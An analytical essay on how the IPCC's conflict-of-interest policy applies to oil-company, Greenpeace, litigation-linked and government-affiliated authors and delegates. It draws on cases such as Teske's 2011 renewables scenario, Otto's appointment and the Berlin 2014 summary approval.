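The first mention comes in the explanation of bias. Some commenters on the earlier draft wanted author teams to cover a range of views and not to exclude business, for example. The task group addressed this concern by treating strong views as bias, to be balanced within the team.

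The second is in the paper's explanation of the waiver, the forerunner of the published exception for a unique contribution: "This would allow, for example, business representatives to continue to participate in IPCC."

Only someone with a conflict needs a waiver, so the task group must have expected that some business representatives, though not necessarily all, would have conflicts and would stay on openly under a published exception. The two remarks are consistent if an industry background counts as bias in some chapters and as a conflict in others, depending on the subject.

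The second remark is only limited evidence, because the task group was explaining its April 2011 proposal, which counted the mere appearance of a conflict as a conflict. Almost any oil-company author would have needed a waiver under that rule. The Panel then narrowed the definition, so fewer business representatives need an exception under the adopted policy than the drafters expected. Even so, it would be surprising if no oil-company author had fallen under the narrower definition.

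Yet the IPCC does not appear to have published an exception for any of them. An author needs an exception only after a finding of conflict, and in March 2026 the IPCC's committee reported that it had found no conflicts among the authors chosen for the current, seventh assessment, so none of them needed one. The IPCC repeated the committee's finding to *L'Humanité* in September. The record for the 1.5°C report and the sixth assessment is incomplete, but critics of Kheshgi, Babiker and the Chevron editor had good reason to bring up any published exception, and their objections do not mention one.

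The drafters intended company employees to take part and readers to be told about their conflicts and the reasons for accepting them. They do take part, but the IPCC instead assures readers that there are no conflicts. This is a loss even for someone who is happy to have oil-company authors, because a published exception would have forced the IPCC to explain why it needed each of them.

It might have found that difficult in Babiker's case, because the exception requires a "unique contribution" and two other people are leading the chapter with him. The IPCC could have argued that few economists combine his experience of IPCC work with knowledge of Africa and of countries that depend on exporting oil. That argument is respectable if the rule is read loosely, but the IPCC did not make it, so readers had no chance to judge it.

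### Evidence of influence on the reports

On these numbers, the industry does not appear to dominate the author teams. The two Aramco employees make up just under 1 per cent of the 223 lead authors whose biographies the reporters checked, KAPSARC's five about 2 per cent, and all 20 flagged authors 9 per cent. These percentages understate the importance of a coordinating lead author, and they may leave out people whose jobs are not on the IPCC's list. They also show only who had an opportunity to influence the text, not what those people did with it.

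The most specific claim about the text is that corporate involvement biased the sixth assessment towards carbon capture and removal. Lindley Mease made this claim in a commentary for Mongabay, an environmental news site. Mease directs a fund that supports grassroots climate movements, which the commentary presents as a better use of money than carbon capture. As evidence of bias, Mease says that an Aramco employee co-led one chapter, a Chevron employee reviewed another, and the "policy summary" mentioned carbon capture more than 800 times after scientists had advised against it in the technical summary.

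That figure is hard to believe for the Summary for Policymakers, which is about fifty pages long and would need to average some sixteen mentions a page. Even a correct count would not show that the companies' employees influenced the text, because carbon capture features heavily in the research that the IPCC has to assess, and Mease does not identify a passage that either employee wrote or changed.

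There is better evidence about another route, the political process of approving the same summary. According to a draft leaked to the *Guardian*, fossil fuel companies and others with money in high-carbon industries were "vested interests" that had obstructed climate policy. The final version left this out. Robert Brulle, a sociologist whose research the report cites, told Truthout that the scientists had done their job and that the political process had removed the material. According to leaked accounts of the negotiations, Saudi Arabia's delegates also pressed for more references to carbon capture and weaker language on shutting down fossil fuel production.

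The wording of the final summary is consistent with this. *The global politics of scientific consensus*, a study of how governments contest the IPCC's findings, notes that the summary uses "phase-out" only once, for "emissions-intensive facilities" rather than fossil fuels. Comparing the leaked draft with the final text cannot show exactly when each phrase disappeared. But delegates negotiate the summary line by line, so Brulle's explanation is much more likely than one that attributes the changes to two company employees working on separate chapters.

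The full report, which governments do not edit in this way, was critical of the industry. Truthout found discussion of the industry's role throughout the nearly 3,000 pages, including a summary of companies' efforts to block climate policy. One chapter, to which Steinberger contributed, challenged the belief that consumer demand alone drives fossil fuel use. If Babiker and the Chevron editor were trying to protect their employers across the whole volume, they had little success. That does not rule out bias in their own chapters, where they had the most influence.

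The testimony of fellow authors is also limited. Steinberger, who worked on the same report, is the best-known critic of such appointments, but in her comments to Truthout she objected to the interest itself and did not describe any case of an oil-company author distorting the text. *Inside the IPCC* draws on years of observing the authors' meetings, but the IPCC gave its researchers no official access to the groups that wrote the chapters, though some groups let them in anyway. Both the researchers and the other authors might have missed a quiet decision about which studies to leave out.

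Pressure from oil-exporting governments on the summary is documented, but there is no comparable evidence that company employees changed the chapters. This is a reason for caution about claiming that Aramco has written IPCC findings. The lack of such evidence does not show that the bureaux were right to find no conflicts, because under the policy an interest only has to be capable of impairing someone's objectivity, without proof that it has.

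The IPCC publishes reviewers' comments and the authors' replies, so researchers could check whether Babiker's chapter team in the sixth assessment rejected criticism of carbon removal more often than other teams rejected comparable criticism, and whether it cited more research funded by oil companies. They would have to allow for differences in subject between chapters, and they still could not tell which author had written each reply.

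## Authors from campaign groups, and authors who assess their own work

One of the first tests of the IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy came in June 2011, weeks after the Panel adopted it, when critics discovered that Sven Teske of Greenpeace had helped write an IPCC chapter that assessed one of his own studies. A related argument broke out in 2025 over Friederike Otto, a climate scientist whose research plaintiffs have cited in lawsuits against oil companies.

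The policy gives campaign groups no special treatment. A Greenpeace employee who assesses energy policy has much the same conflict as an oil company's economist. The case against Otto is weaker, because being cited in court does not give a scientist a conflict. Both disputes also raise the question of how authors should treat their own research, which the policy hardly addresses.

### The 77 per cent scenario

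On 9 May 2011 the IPCC released the summary of a special report on renewable energy. It opened its press release by saying that renewables could provide "close to 80 percent" of the world's energy supply by mid-century with the right public policies. The IPCC did not publish the full report until 14 June, so for five weeks nobody outside the organization could read the chapter the figure came from.

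Steve McIntyre looked up the figure the same day and, in Climate Audit's *IPCC WG3 and the Greenpeace Karaoke* (2011), traced it to chapter 10. The chapter assessed 164 scenarios, or projections of how the world's energy system might develop under stated assumptions, and examined four in depth. One of the four reached 77 per cent. That scenario came from a 2010 study whose first author, Teske, was one of the chapter's nine lead authors.

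The study had started as a joint report by Greenpeace and the European Renewable Energy Council, an umbrella group for the renewables industry, with Teske as project manager and lead author. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's Chair, had written a preface calling the work "comprehensive and rigorous". Teske replied on the Greenpeace website that the industry had provided key technical data and that the German Aerospace Center had done the modelling.

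The scenario assumed no carbon capture, an end to nuclear power by 2045 and large gains in energy efficiency. The world's energy supply would fall from about 490 exajoules in 2008 to 407 in 2050, with renewables providing 314. In the scenario with the lowest renewable share of the four, renewables provided 15 per cent of a much larger total, 749 exajoules. The 77 per cent therefore depended heavily on the world using less energy, since the same amount of renewable energy would be only 42 per cent of that larger total.

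McIntyre called for everyone in Working Group III to be dismissed. The next day Mark Lynas, a British environmental writer who supports both nuclear power and renewables, also wrote about the story, which made it harder to reject as another attack by the IPCC's usual opponents. *Warmist Mark Lynas* (Nelson, 2011) reproduces part of his post. Lynas wrote that campaigners should not be allowed to become lead authors "and thereby review their own work", and that the IPCC had let Greenpeace dictate its conclusion.

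These criticisms combined three separate complaints: that the press release was misleading, that Teske worked for Greenpeace, and that he had assessed his own study.

### The press release

The complaint about the press release was largely justified. The report's summary gave 77 per cent as the top of the range, and in just over half of the scenarios, renewables supplied more than 27 per cent of the world's energy in 2050. In It for the Gold's *two empty kerfuffles* (2011) quotes the summary in defence of the IPCC. An article from *The Economist*, which Our Climate Today (2011) reposted, said the press release had made the report look like "a piece of renewables boosterism".

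Carbon Brief's *IPCC SRREN report reveals legitimate issues with the organisation's communications* (2011) reached a similar view. It found that the press release gave one optimistic scenario too much prominence and did not mention that the scenario assumed falling energy use. But the release's second paragraph identified the scenario's figure as the upper end of the range, and a later paragraph gave the 15 per cent figure.

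Ottmar Edenhofer, co-chair of Working Group III, relied on those later paragraphs in his defence. McIntyre replied in Climate Audit's *Responses from IPCC SRREN* (2011) that the paragraphs did not support the opening sentence's claim that the report "shows" 80 per cent was possible. He was right that including a scenario in a report does not show that the scenario is achievable.

But none of this was evidence of a conflict of interest. Climate Audit's *Lynas' Questions* reproduces an email in which Edenhofer explained that Nick Nuttall, a UNEP spokesperson standing in for the IPCC's own, wrote the first draft of the press release. The Secretariat, the Working Group's co-chairs and its support staff then reviewed it. Teske had no part in the press release and was not among the summary's 42 authors. A ban on Greenpeace authors would not have stopped a press officer from leading with the highest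 number.

Pachauri's preface was more awkward for the IPCC, because he was its Chair and had praised a campaign group's study that the IPCC then publicised. But Edenhofer did not list him among the people who reviewed the press release, and the policy treats praise for a study as an opinion rather than an interest.

### Teske's employer

Lynas objected to Teske's job as well as to his role in the study. He also saw a commercial conflict, since the renewables industry stood to gain most if governments acted on the report.

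Edenhofer answered that the German government had nominated Teske and that the IPCC tries to draw on expertise from business and non-governmental organisations as well as universities. Teske added that he was one of seven experts chosen from Germany and one of more than 120 authors, who all had to respond to long lists of review comments. He called it "preposterous" to suggest that he or Greenpeace could dictate a conclusion.

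Greenpeace's UK director, John Sauven, told The Independent that Exxon, Chevron and the French nuclear operator EDF contributed to the IPCC too (*Climate change panel in hot water again over 'biased' energy report*). Carbon Brief found that the nine lead authors on Teske's chapter also included Raymond Wright of the Petroleum Corporation of Jamaica.

These are good answers to the charge that Greenpeace controlled the report, but poor answers to the charge that Teske had a conflict of interest. A government's nomination does not remove an author's interests. Saudi Arabia, for example, nominated Mustafa Babiker of Saudi Aramco for the seventh assessment. Wright's presence might have balanced Teske's opinions, but it would not have offset a conflict of interest.

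Lynas's commercial argument is less convincing, since Teske worked for Greenpeace and not for the companies that would sell the turbines. The argument still has some force, because the policy also covers an unfair advantage for any organisation, and the industry's umbrella group had been a partner in the study. If the partnership was still active, today's IPCC form would require Teske to declare it, as the form's guidance covers the relevant interests of people's sponsors, funders and current contractual partners.

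### One study among 164

Edenhofer replied most fully to the third complaint in *Different views ensure IPCC balance*, a July 2011 commentary for *Nature Climate Change*. He argued that leading experts will have written some of the research they assess. He cited a US National Academies rule that reviewing one's own work is not generally a conflict if the work is "just part of the wider body of material" under review. Teske's scenario was one of 164, and the whole team had decided to examine it in depth.

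Edenhofer took the rule from the task group's IPCC background paper, but he left out the second half. According to the paper, people have a conflict of interest if they take part in a review whose central purpose is to critically examine their own work or their employer's.

He also wrote that the IPCC shared the Academies' view. The background paper presents it only as the Academies' rule, and the Panel included neither half in its policy. One government had complained that an early draft did not adequately cover "scientific conflicts". The task group responded by requiring people to disclose all significant and relevant non-financial interests, and thought this was enough. A Working Group's bureau can still treat an author's stake in a study as a "professional" interest, but the policy gives it no guidance on when to do so. The current form also has no question about whether a chapter will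 assess the author's own research.

The Academies' rule is sensible for most authors. A glaciologist who wrote five of the 800 papers her chapter cites has little power to promote her own work, and excluding everyone like her would leave the chapter to people who don't research glaciers. Other lead authors of Teske's chapter also had work under assessment. The 164 scenarios came from an article by two of them, Volker Krey and Leon Clarke. McIntyre mentioned this, but his objection was to Teske.

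The rule works less well when a chapter singles out particular studies. Teske's scenario made up only 0.6 per cent of the scenarios in the chapter, but it was one of the four examined in depth and the only one in the first sentence of the press release. An author whose study is a tiny part of the literature can still have a large stake in which studies the chapter discusses.

It therefore matters who picked the four scenarios. On 16 June Lynas asked Edenhofer whether Teske had been involved in the choice, and two days later McIntyre noted that Edenhofer had not answered. Edenhofer's July commentary says that the choice was made by the team, "not by any single author". That would be true whether Teske argued for his own study or took no part. The choice is easy to defend, because the four scenarios were meant to represent the full range and his was at the top of it. But readers cannot tell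 whether he helped to make it.

The rule can also fail when a technology is new. If there are only six studies of it, and the chapter's authors wrote three, there is no wider body of research to dilute their influence. Counting papers also misses an author who has written few of them but invented the method the others use.

Carbon Brief defended the chapter by saying that a peer-reviewed journal, *Energy Efficiency*, had published Teske's study, and that there was no evidence he had been the only person on the team to assess it. This answers Lynas's description of the study as propaganda. However, peer review tests whether a paper is good enough to publish, and the IPCC chapter team also had to decide how much weight the study deserved beside 163 others. McIntyre suspected that nobody at the IPCC had independently checked the scenario, but he offered this as a guess and admitted that he did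 not know whether the assessment would have been more thorough without Teske.

Recusal would have dealt with most of the problem. Teske could have left the choice of scenarios, and the text about his own, to the chapter's ten other authors, while still answering their questions and helping to assess the rest. The chapter would have lost very little, and a published note of his recusal would have answered the question Lynas later asked.

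### Friederike Otto and the lawsuits

Otto is a professor at Imperial College London and one of three coordinating lead authors of the seventh assessment's chapter on regional climate change and extreme weather. She co-founded World Weather Attribution, which studies how much climate change has made particular heatwaves, floods and storms more likely or more severe. As an example of this kind of research, *The Merchants of Doubt are coming for Extreme Event Attribution science* (Dessler, 2026) cites estimates from several groups that climate change increased Hurricane Harvey's rainfall over Houston by 15 to 38 per cent.

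Such figures are useful to people seeking compensation. Clark, Schonhardt and Harvey (2025) report in *Climate critics try to discredit IPCC author for linking disasters* that American cities, counties, states and tribes have brought more than three dozen climate lawsuits against the oil and gas industry since 2017. Some cite Otto's work, including a $51 billion claim by Multnomah County, Oregon, over a deadly heatwave in 2021.

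Roger Pielke Jr., now at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, attacked her appointment in the *New York Post*. He argued in *UN abandons science and hires climate change zealots who damn the facts* (Pielke, 2025) that researchers had invented event attribution to get round peer review, attract media coverage and support lawsuits. He quoted Otto as saying that event attribution was "originally suggested with the courts in mind".

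Otto told Clark and colleagues that Pielke had taken this out of context. She said she had been talking about a 2003 paper in which the Oxford scientist Myles Allen raised the idea of suing polluters, and that this did not mean all research since then had been done for the sake of litigation. She added that her group's methods and many of its studies had been peer reviewed, that review had never changed the numbers, and that some studies found no effect of climate change. Her reply is reasonable, because even if Allen had lawsuits in mind in 2003, that would be little evidence of the motives of scientists who use the method today.

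Pielke has a better argument about the makeup of the chapter team. The IPCC has traditionally looked for changes in weather statistics over decades and then for their causes, whereas event attribution starts from a single event. Pielke writes in *A Takeover of the IPCC* that nine of the chapter's 20 authors, including two of its three leaders, focus on event attribution, and that few if any are experts in the older approach. He also quotes Otto as saying that leading the chapter gives her "a lot of opportunity to shape the structure and focus".

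The count is less reliable than it sounds. Pielke compiled it with Google Scholar and ChatGPT, and AEI's *A Takeover of the IPCC* says in a caption that the highlighted researchers "have published on" event attribution, which doesn't mean they focus on it. According to Clark and colleagues, most climate scientists regard the two approaches as complementary.

In the same caption, Pielke assumes that the authors are excellent scientists and sincere in their beliefs, but calls them a "highly concentrated subset of perspectives". This is a complaint about bias, which the policy addresses by making the team more balanced. If he is right about the missing expertise, the Working Group should add specialists in long-term trends, but it would not need to remove Otto.

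The chapter may also have to assess Otto's own research. Her publications, listed in DBU's *CV Prof. Dr. Friederike Otto*, include a 2023 paper on how climate change increased extreme monsoon rainfall in Pakistan. Pielke cites a 2025 modelling study which found that more carbon dioxide would not necessarily make Pakistan's rainfall worse. If the chapter compares these results, somebody other than Otto should write the comparison. Her papers are a small part of the research on extreme weather, so she would probably not have a conflict under the Academies' rule. But she is a leading developer of the method, and how much the IPCC relies on it will affect the standing of all her work.

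Jakob Zscheischler, who is writing the chapter with her, said he had "absolutely no concerns". He and Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, pointed to teamwork and outside review as safeguards. Defenders of oil-company authors cite the same safeguards, which are no stronger in her case.

By June 2026 the argument had spread to the US Congress. Dessler quotes a House of Representatives committee's press release about a letter on a separate body, the Attribution Committee. The letter raised possible conflicts of interest among members with links to non-profit groups that support climate lawsuits. Dessler called this "innuendo" and said there was no evidence of bias. He may well be right, but Babiker's defenders could also say there is no evidence that Babiker is biased. A better defence of Otto is that her critics have not identified an interest that would amount to a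 conflict.

### Citations in court and testimony in court

The IPCC asks in the sixth question on its form whether people "are" providing expert opinion or testimony on the subject of their IPCC work for an organisation, as part of a regulatory, legislative or judicial process. Clark and colleagues report that lawsuits have cited Otto's research, but they don't report that she has testified in any. On those facts she can answer "No", because publishing a paper that a lawyer later cites does not in itself count as testifying.

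The answer would change if her involvement did:

| Involvement in a lawsuit | Answer to the question |
|---|---|
| Lawyers cite her published papers | No |
| She is writing an expert report for a county, for a fee | Yes, and the fee also belongs under consulting |
| She is writing the same report without payment | Yes, because the question does not mention payment |
| She testified last year and the case is over | No, because the question covers only current testimony |

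A paid witness whose evidence rests on event attribution would have a serious conflict in a chapter that judges the method's reliability. The task group's April 2011 IPCC proposal listed expert witness work among the financial interests that people had to disclose. The adopted policy covers consulting but does not mention expert witness work. Leaving out past testimony is a weakness, because a scientist who has defended a method under oath may find it hard to criticise that method a few months later. The World Health Organization asked its experts about positions they had taken in testimony over the previous three years.

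Even if Otto answered "No" to the question on testimony, she would still have to declare her work for World Weather Attribution. The seventh question covers professional activities that outsiders could think might give rise to a conflict, and her work for the group plainly qualifies after the criticism of 2025. She may also need to declare the group's funders. Pielke notes that the Bezos Earth Fund pays for part of its work. Whether that counts as research support depends on whether she benefits from the money and whether the fund has an interest in the subject. Because the forms are confidential, outsiders cannot tell what she declared.

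The same answers should apply to someone on the other side. A university engineer would not have a conflict just because ExxonMobil's lawyers cited her papers on carbon capture. If the company were paying her to testify, she would have to disclose it and would probably have a conflict in a chapter on carbon capture.

### Greenpeace and an oil company under the same rules

Lynas offered a hypothetical case as a test of consistency. In its opening, which Smith (2011) reproduces in *The IPCC Shoots Itself in the Foot ... Again*, an ExxonMobil engineer is a lead author of an IPCC report on the future of fossil fuels, and he and his colleagues choose four items from the literature for special treatment. Discover's *Climate Critics That Won't Muzzle Themselves* reports that Lynas then asked how this differed from what had happened with the renewables report.

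The problem with an author assessing his own study is the same whoever employs him. McIntyre accepted this, writing that it would also be unacceptable for oil-company authors to assess their own scenarios. The employer also needs examining, so the table applies the policy to two people writing the same chapter on energy.

| Part of the policy | Greenpeace employee | Oil-company employee |
|---|---|---|
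| Paragraph 16: is the job a financial interest to disclose? | Yes | Yes |
| Paragraph 11: could it significantly impair objectivity? | Yes; the employer campaigns for a particular answer | Yes; the employer's sales depend on the answer |
| Paragraph 11: could it create an unfair advantage for an organisation? | Possibly, for Greenpeace's campaigns or its industry partners | Possibly, for the company's products |
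| Paragraph 12: does the author stand to make a direct and material gain? | Not normally | Not normally, unless the author has shares or a bonus at stake |
| Paragraph 13: does the author's honesty matter? | No | No |

The one real difference the text supports is the size of the employer's financial stake. Greenpeace does not sell energy, while an oil company could gain or lose a great deal of money if governments acted on the chapter. A bureau could therefore more easily find an unfair advantage in the oil company's case.

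The difference is much smaller when the bureau considers objectivity, because it has to ask what the author would risk by reaching an unwelcome conclusion. An Aramco economist might find it uncomfortable to write that governments should expect oil demand to collapse, and a Greenpeace campaigner might find it just as uncomfortable to write that the world will need new nuclear power stations.

The policy also offers more reassurance about unpaid links than about jobs. Under paragraph 15, board seats are not necessarily conflicts, but paragraph 16, on financial interests such as employment, includes no similar assurance. An unpaid member of Greenpeace's board could therefore rely on paragraph 15 more easily than its paid staff can. Working Group I's interim rules would have covered the board member as well as the staff.

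The policy's text does not support distinguishing between organisations by their motives, although many people think that Greenpeace works for the public good and oil companies work for their shareholders. Paragraph 12 protects an author's sincere opinions, but not a salary from an organisation that shares them.

Under the broader reading of the IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy, both employees have a conflict when they assess policies central to their employers' work, but neither does under the narrow reading, which requires a direct and material gain. A critic who wants to exclude only one of them needs an argument from outside the conflict-of-interest policy.

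The IPCC has at least been consistent. Edenhofer defended Teske in 2011, the IPCC defended Otto's selection in 2025, and in September 2026 it rejected criticism of authors who work with the oil and gas industry, as ZDFheute's *IPCC* (2026) reported. The blog post *Renewables, the IPCC and Greenpeace* (2011) suggested that authors with a stake in the subject are acceptable if they are a minority and come from all walks of life. This is a respectable principle that could justify the IPCC's openness, but it is not the one in the policy.

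The complaints about Teske also need to be kept separate because a remedy for one would not necessarily have resolved the other. If the IPCC had replaced him with one of his co-authors from the German Aerospace Center, the chapter would no longer have had a Greenpeace employee, but an author would still have been assessing his or her own study. If it had moved him to a chapter that did not use his research, the bureau would still have had to decide whether his job was a conflict there.

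## Government employees, negotiators and delegates

Sven Teske of Greenpeace and Mustafa Babiker of Saudi Aramco both became IPCC authors after a government nominated them. Governments have at least as much at stake in the findings as campaign groups and companies, because the reports inform climate policy negotiations. The conflict-of-interest policy covers scientists who work for governments and, to some extent, those who negotiate for them. It does not cover the delegates who approve each summary line by line, even when they negotiate on the subject of the text.

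### Governments at every stage

An oil company that wants an employee on an author team needs others to nominate and select them, but governments take part in almost every step, from nominating authors to approving the summary. Under the IPCC's procedures (IPCC, 2013), each government's focal point, its official contact with the IPCC, draws up a list of the country's experts. The Working Groups' bureaux can also choose people known for their publications.

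Governments also choose the IPCC's leadership. The IPCC's *Record of nominations received* (2023) lists each candidate for the Bureau under the country that nominated them. Algeria, for example, nominated a candidate for vice chair through its foreign ministry, and Australia did so through its focal point. *New assessment cycle*, a study of how the IPCC plans its reports, describes how governments steer the next assessment through these elections and the drafting of the outline.

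The IPCC also depends on governments for money. They make voluntary contributions to its trust fund, and some host the technical support units. According to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is ‘unprecedented’ in IPCC history* (2025), the United States has provided 30 per cent of all direct contributions since the IPCC began, but paid nothing in the first half of 2025. By the end of June, the IPCC had received 1.2 million Swiss francs for the year, against spending of 2.9 million. Large contributors therefore have influence over what the organisation can afford to do, but this does not in itself give them influence over its findings.

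A government's nomination of a scientist is weak evidence of a conflict of interest. As the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The IPCC* explains, it does not mean that the government endorses the scientist's views or expects the scientist to represent its own. The bureaux' freedom to choose experts who are not on the official lists helps keep nominations from taking on that meaning. Russia would like to restrict that freedom, and in IPCC (2026), a collection of governments' proposals for changing the rules, it asked for "unconditional priority" for government-nominated experts.

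### Paragraph 17

The policy has one rule specifically about acting for a government. Under paragraph 17, people who lead or help prepare a report should avoid being in a position to "approve, adopt, or accept" their own text on behalf of any government. Governments "adopt" the longer part of a Synthesis Report by going through it section by section rather than line by line.

Suppose a lead author has written about methane from rice fields, and her agriculture ministry wants her in its delegation when the summary comes up for approval. She would be there as an author to explain what the research supports, and as a delegate to get wording that suits her government. Under paragraph 17, she should choose one role. This is sensible because other delegates could not otherwise tell in which role she was speaking, and approval is a poor check on authors who can approve their own work.

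The rule, though, covers only the approval of text in which she was "directly involved". She could apparently represent her government when the session moved on to another chapter's findings, and she could also help write the government's official comments on her own chapter.

It is also unclear what happens to someone who ignores paragraph 17. The IPCC procedures for resolving conflicts apply to conflicts "defined in paragraph 11", which does not mention approval. But the guidance on the disclosure form refers people to paragraphs 11 to 17 for the definition of a conflict.

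### Bureau members who negotiate

Paragraph 17 does not address scientists who help lead the IPCC and also negotiate for their country under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). The Conflict of Interest Committee, most of whose members are IPCC leaders, repeatedly considered this problem between 2013 and 2015. The IPCC review of 2016 describes what the Committee did.

In March 2013 the committee advised its own members to distance themselves from their role as government delegates at UNFCCC meetings and to keep the two roles strictly separate. Its advice on separate seating at approval sessions came from the same meeting. A co-chair who defends a draft from behind her country's nameplate looks like that country's delegate. Seating her elsewhere is easy, but it changes only how her role appears to others.

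That October the committee considered the case of a co-chair who also represented her government in UNFCCC negotiations. It asked her for a revised form explaining how the two roles fitted together. It also asked its outside advisers, the Expert Advisory Group, to what extent a Bureau member has a conflict of interest if she also belongs to a delegation in climate negotiations.

The committee discussed the advisers' answer in Berlin in April 2014 and agreed with it. Because governments nominate the Bureau's members, the advisers thought members should disclose the nature and extent of their ties to other bodies related to climate science, including the UNFCCC, to help the committee look for potential conflicts. The advice was useful, and the first question on today's form covers such ties. But as the review reports it, the opinion did not settle whether negotiating for a government is a conflict.

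At the same meeting, the committee decided that the co-chair had no conflict of interest. But it advised her to avoid acting as a national negotiator on topics she dealt with at the IPCC, to "minimize the perception" of a conflict.

The finding is hard to reconcile with paragraph 11. Co-chairs are responsible for drafting their Working Group's Summary for Policymakers, while negotiators have to defend a national position. If both jobs concern the same topic, the second could significantly impair someone's objectivity in the first, and under the policy it doesn't matter whether this particular person would resist the pressure. The committee may have had good reasons for clearing her, for example if she had only a small part in the delegation or negotiated mainly on other subjects. But it in effect advised her to recuse herself, which is a remedy for a conflict, and because it had found no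 conflict, she was free to ignore the advice.

Discussions around the October 2015 Bureau elections produced two broader recommendations. One was that members of the Executive Committee should not hold key roles in their national delegations to the UNFCCC or advisory roles in other bodies. The other concerned Bureau members who also serve as national focal points. They may have a conflict of interest, because the Bureau leads the preparation of the reports and a focal point acts for a government that commissions and reviews them.

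This second combination could be awkward under the IPCC's procedures, because the same person could put a compatriot on the national list, help select him as an author, and later send him the government's official comments on his chapter.

The Panel has amended the policy twice since then without adding either recommendation. A Bureau member can therefore still be a negotiator or a focal point, provided the committee finds no unresolved conflict.

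### A scientist, a negotiator and a delegate

All three may work for the same ministry, but it expects different things of them.

A sea-level specialist at a national weather service is employed to measure and explain. The bureau reviewing her for conflicts of interest would have little reason to find one if she joined a chapter on sea level. A rule excluding everyone on a public payroll would do a lot of damage, especially in countries where the state employs most of the available experts.

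Whether a government job creates a conflict depends on the job and the chapter. An official who designed her country's coal subsidies has a professional interest in how an energy chapter judges them, and could well have a conflict under paragraph 11. She is closer to an economist at a state-owned oil company than to the sea-level specialist. She would have to declare her post on the form only if outsiders might see it as a conflict.

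Suppose a lead author who is assessing whether international carbon markets work also negotiates the UNFCCC's rules for them. He must declare this under the form's first question. He has a conflict on the broader reading of the policy, since it would be hard for him to write that a scheme has failed and then go back to defending it as a negotiator, but not on the narrow reading, because he gains nothing material. If he negotiated on carbon markets but wrote about ocean chemistry, disclosure would probably be enough. The 2015 advice would not help his bureau in either case, because it was addressed to the Executive Committee and not to authors.

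The policy does not apply to delegates at approval sessions, and extending it to them would not be simple. Its test of objectivity concerns people's duties for the IPCC, whereas delegates' duties are to their governments. Its other test, for unfair advantage, fits better, since a sentence that strengthens one country's position in the next negotiations could count as such an advantage.

### What delegates can do without disclosing anything

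Delegates speak openly for their countries. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *62nd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-62)* (2025) identifies countries by name when it reports their arguments. At that session, in Hangzhou, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela wanted the record of the previous meeting to leave out a reference to removing fossil fuel subsidies, saying that delegates had barely discussed the subject.

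Delegates do not have to declare who employs them, whether they also negotiate at the UNFCCC, or whether they own shares in an energy company, even though a single delegate can hold up the entire summary. The IPCC requires unpaid scientists to disclose all of this before they can write part of a chapter.

There are good reasons for this arrangement. Delegates are already known to represent their governments, so disclosing that on a form would be pointless. Approval also gives the reports much of their weight. An IPCC fact sheet (2024) describes the approval process as a dialogue between the governments that will use a report and the scientists who wrote it, with the governments' endorsement "underpinning the report's authority". A government that has agreed to a sentence will find it harder to dismiss it later. The Associated Press' *UN climate report balances science and politics* (2014)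 reports that Chris Field, then a co-chair of Working Group II, also found many of the delegates' interventions "incredibly helpful" in making the text clearer.

The authors are also in the room. Live Science's *How are IPCC reports written* says they can veto wording they consider inaccurate, but the IPCC's procedures for approving summaries require only that coordinating lead authors "should be consulted" to keep the summary consistent with the full report. In practice, an author's factual objection presumably carries a lot of weight, since delegates would have to overrule it in front of everyone.

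Even a real veto would only keep false statements out of the summary, and delegates could still remove true ones. Field compared the scientists' power to a two-way valve, because they can move findings into or out of the summary, and the governments' to a one-way valve, because they can only take findings out.

### Berlin, April 2014

Governments cut many findings from the summary of Working Group III's part of the fifth assessment when they met in Berlin to approve it. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist, was one of two coordinating lead authors of the chapter on international cooperation and had helped draft the corresponding section of the summary. He sent the co-chairs a letter of complaint afterwards and published it in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (Stavins 2014).

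The delegates reached his section at about ten o'clock on the Friday night. They were unwilling to discuss it in the full session, so the co-chairs set up a small contact group and gave it two hours to find acceptable wording behind closed doors. Several of the group's government members, perhaps most, introduced themselves as UNFCCC negotiators, and the section assessed research on international climate agreements, including the ones they were negotiating.

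According to Stavins, nearly all the government delegates rejected any text that did not suit their negotiating positions. One country's dissent was enough to stop the process, and the group cut some examples because one or two governments objected to them. It deleted almost 75 per cent of the section, including nearly all the explanations and examples under its headings. At about three in the morning, the full session approved what remained.

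Stavins blamed the procedure rather than any particular country or the delegates, who he thought were doing their jobs. He said they had an "irreconcilable conflict of interest" because they were asked to approve an assessment of their own work. That same week in Berlin, the Conflict of Interest Committee advised a co-chair not to negotiate on topics she handled for the IPCC. But nothing in the policy discouraged the negotiators in the contact group from working on IPCC text about topics they negotiated.

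Ottmar Edenhofer and his two fellow co-chairs replied on 28 April in the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2 (International Cooperation)* (2014). They pointed out that the authors had also agreed to the final text and that the deletions did not affect the full report. They argued that the summary was therefore scientifically credible and represented "the current consensus between governments", even if scientists would have liked a much broader one.

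Stavins had his own interest in the matter, because the governments cut his text. But the co-chairs did not dispute his account of the deletions, and they confirmed that the group had removed passages because governments were unlikely to approve them. The authors' agreement is a weak defence of the deletions, because it was one in the morning, any government could block the section, and they had to choose between a short text and possibly none.

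The point about the full report is stronger. Stavins himself stressed that the chapters and the longer Technical Summary were untouched, and he urged the IPCC to draw attention to those instead. But the document written for policymakers lost much of what researchers had found about policymakers' own agreements.

Governments also influence a summary before the session starts. The academic study *Governmental Approval* observes that authors have to take governments' competing interests into account while they draft. The Berlin section had already gone through months of revision in response to governments' comments. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* describes a later dispute, in 2023, in which major emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, weakened the summary of the sixth assessment's Synthesis Report.

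### Possible remedies

A disclosure form would not have protected Stavins's section, since the delegates themselves told him they were negotiators. Disclosure would be more useful for private interests, such as a delegate's shares or a second job with an energy company, which colleagues could not infer from the delegate's official role.

Separating the roles would do more. The Panel could extend the idea behind paragraph 17 and ask governments not to send people to approve text about negotiations they take part in. Large delegations could manage this easily, but a small island state might have only one official who follows climate policy. Such countries already struggle to be present. The Hangzhou session overran by more than 30 hours, and many of the smallest delegations had left before the final decisions.

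The IPCC could also publish who asked for each deletion. Readers can look up the Indian government's written comments on the Himalayan glaciers, but not which governments in the Berlin contact group objected to which sentences. A named government might still insist on a deletion, but it would have to defend its reasons in public.

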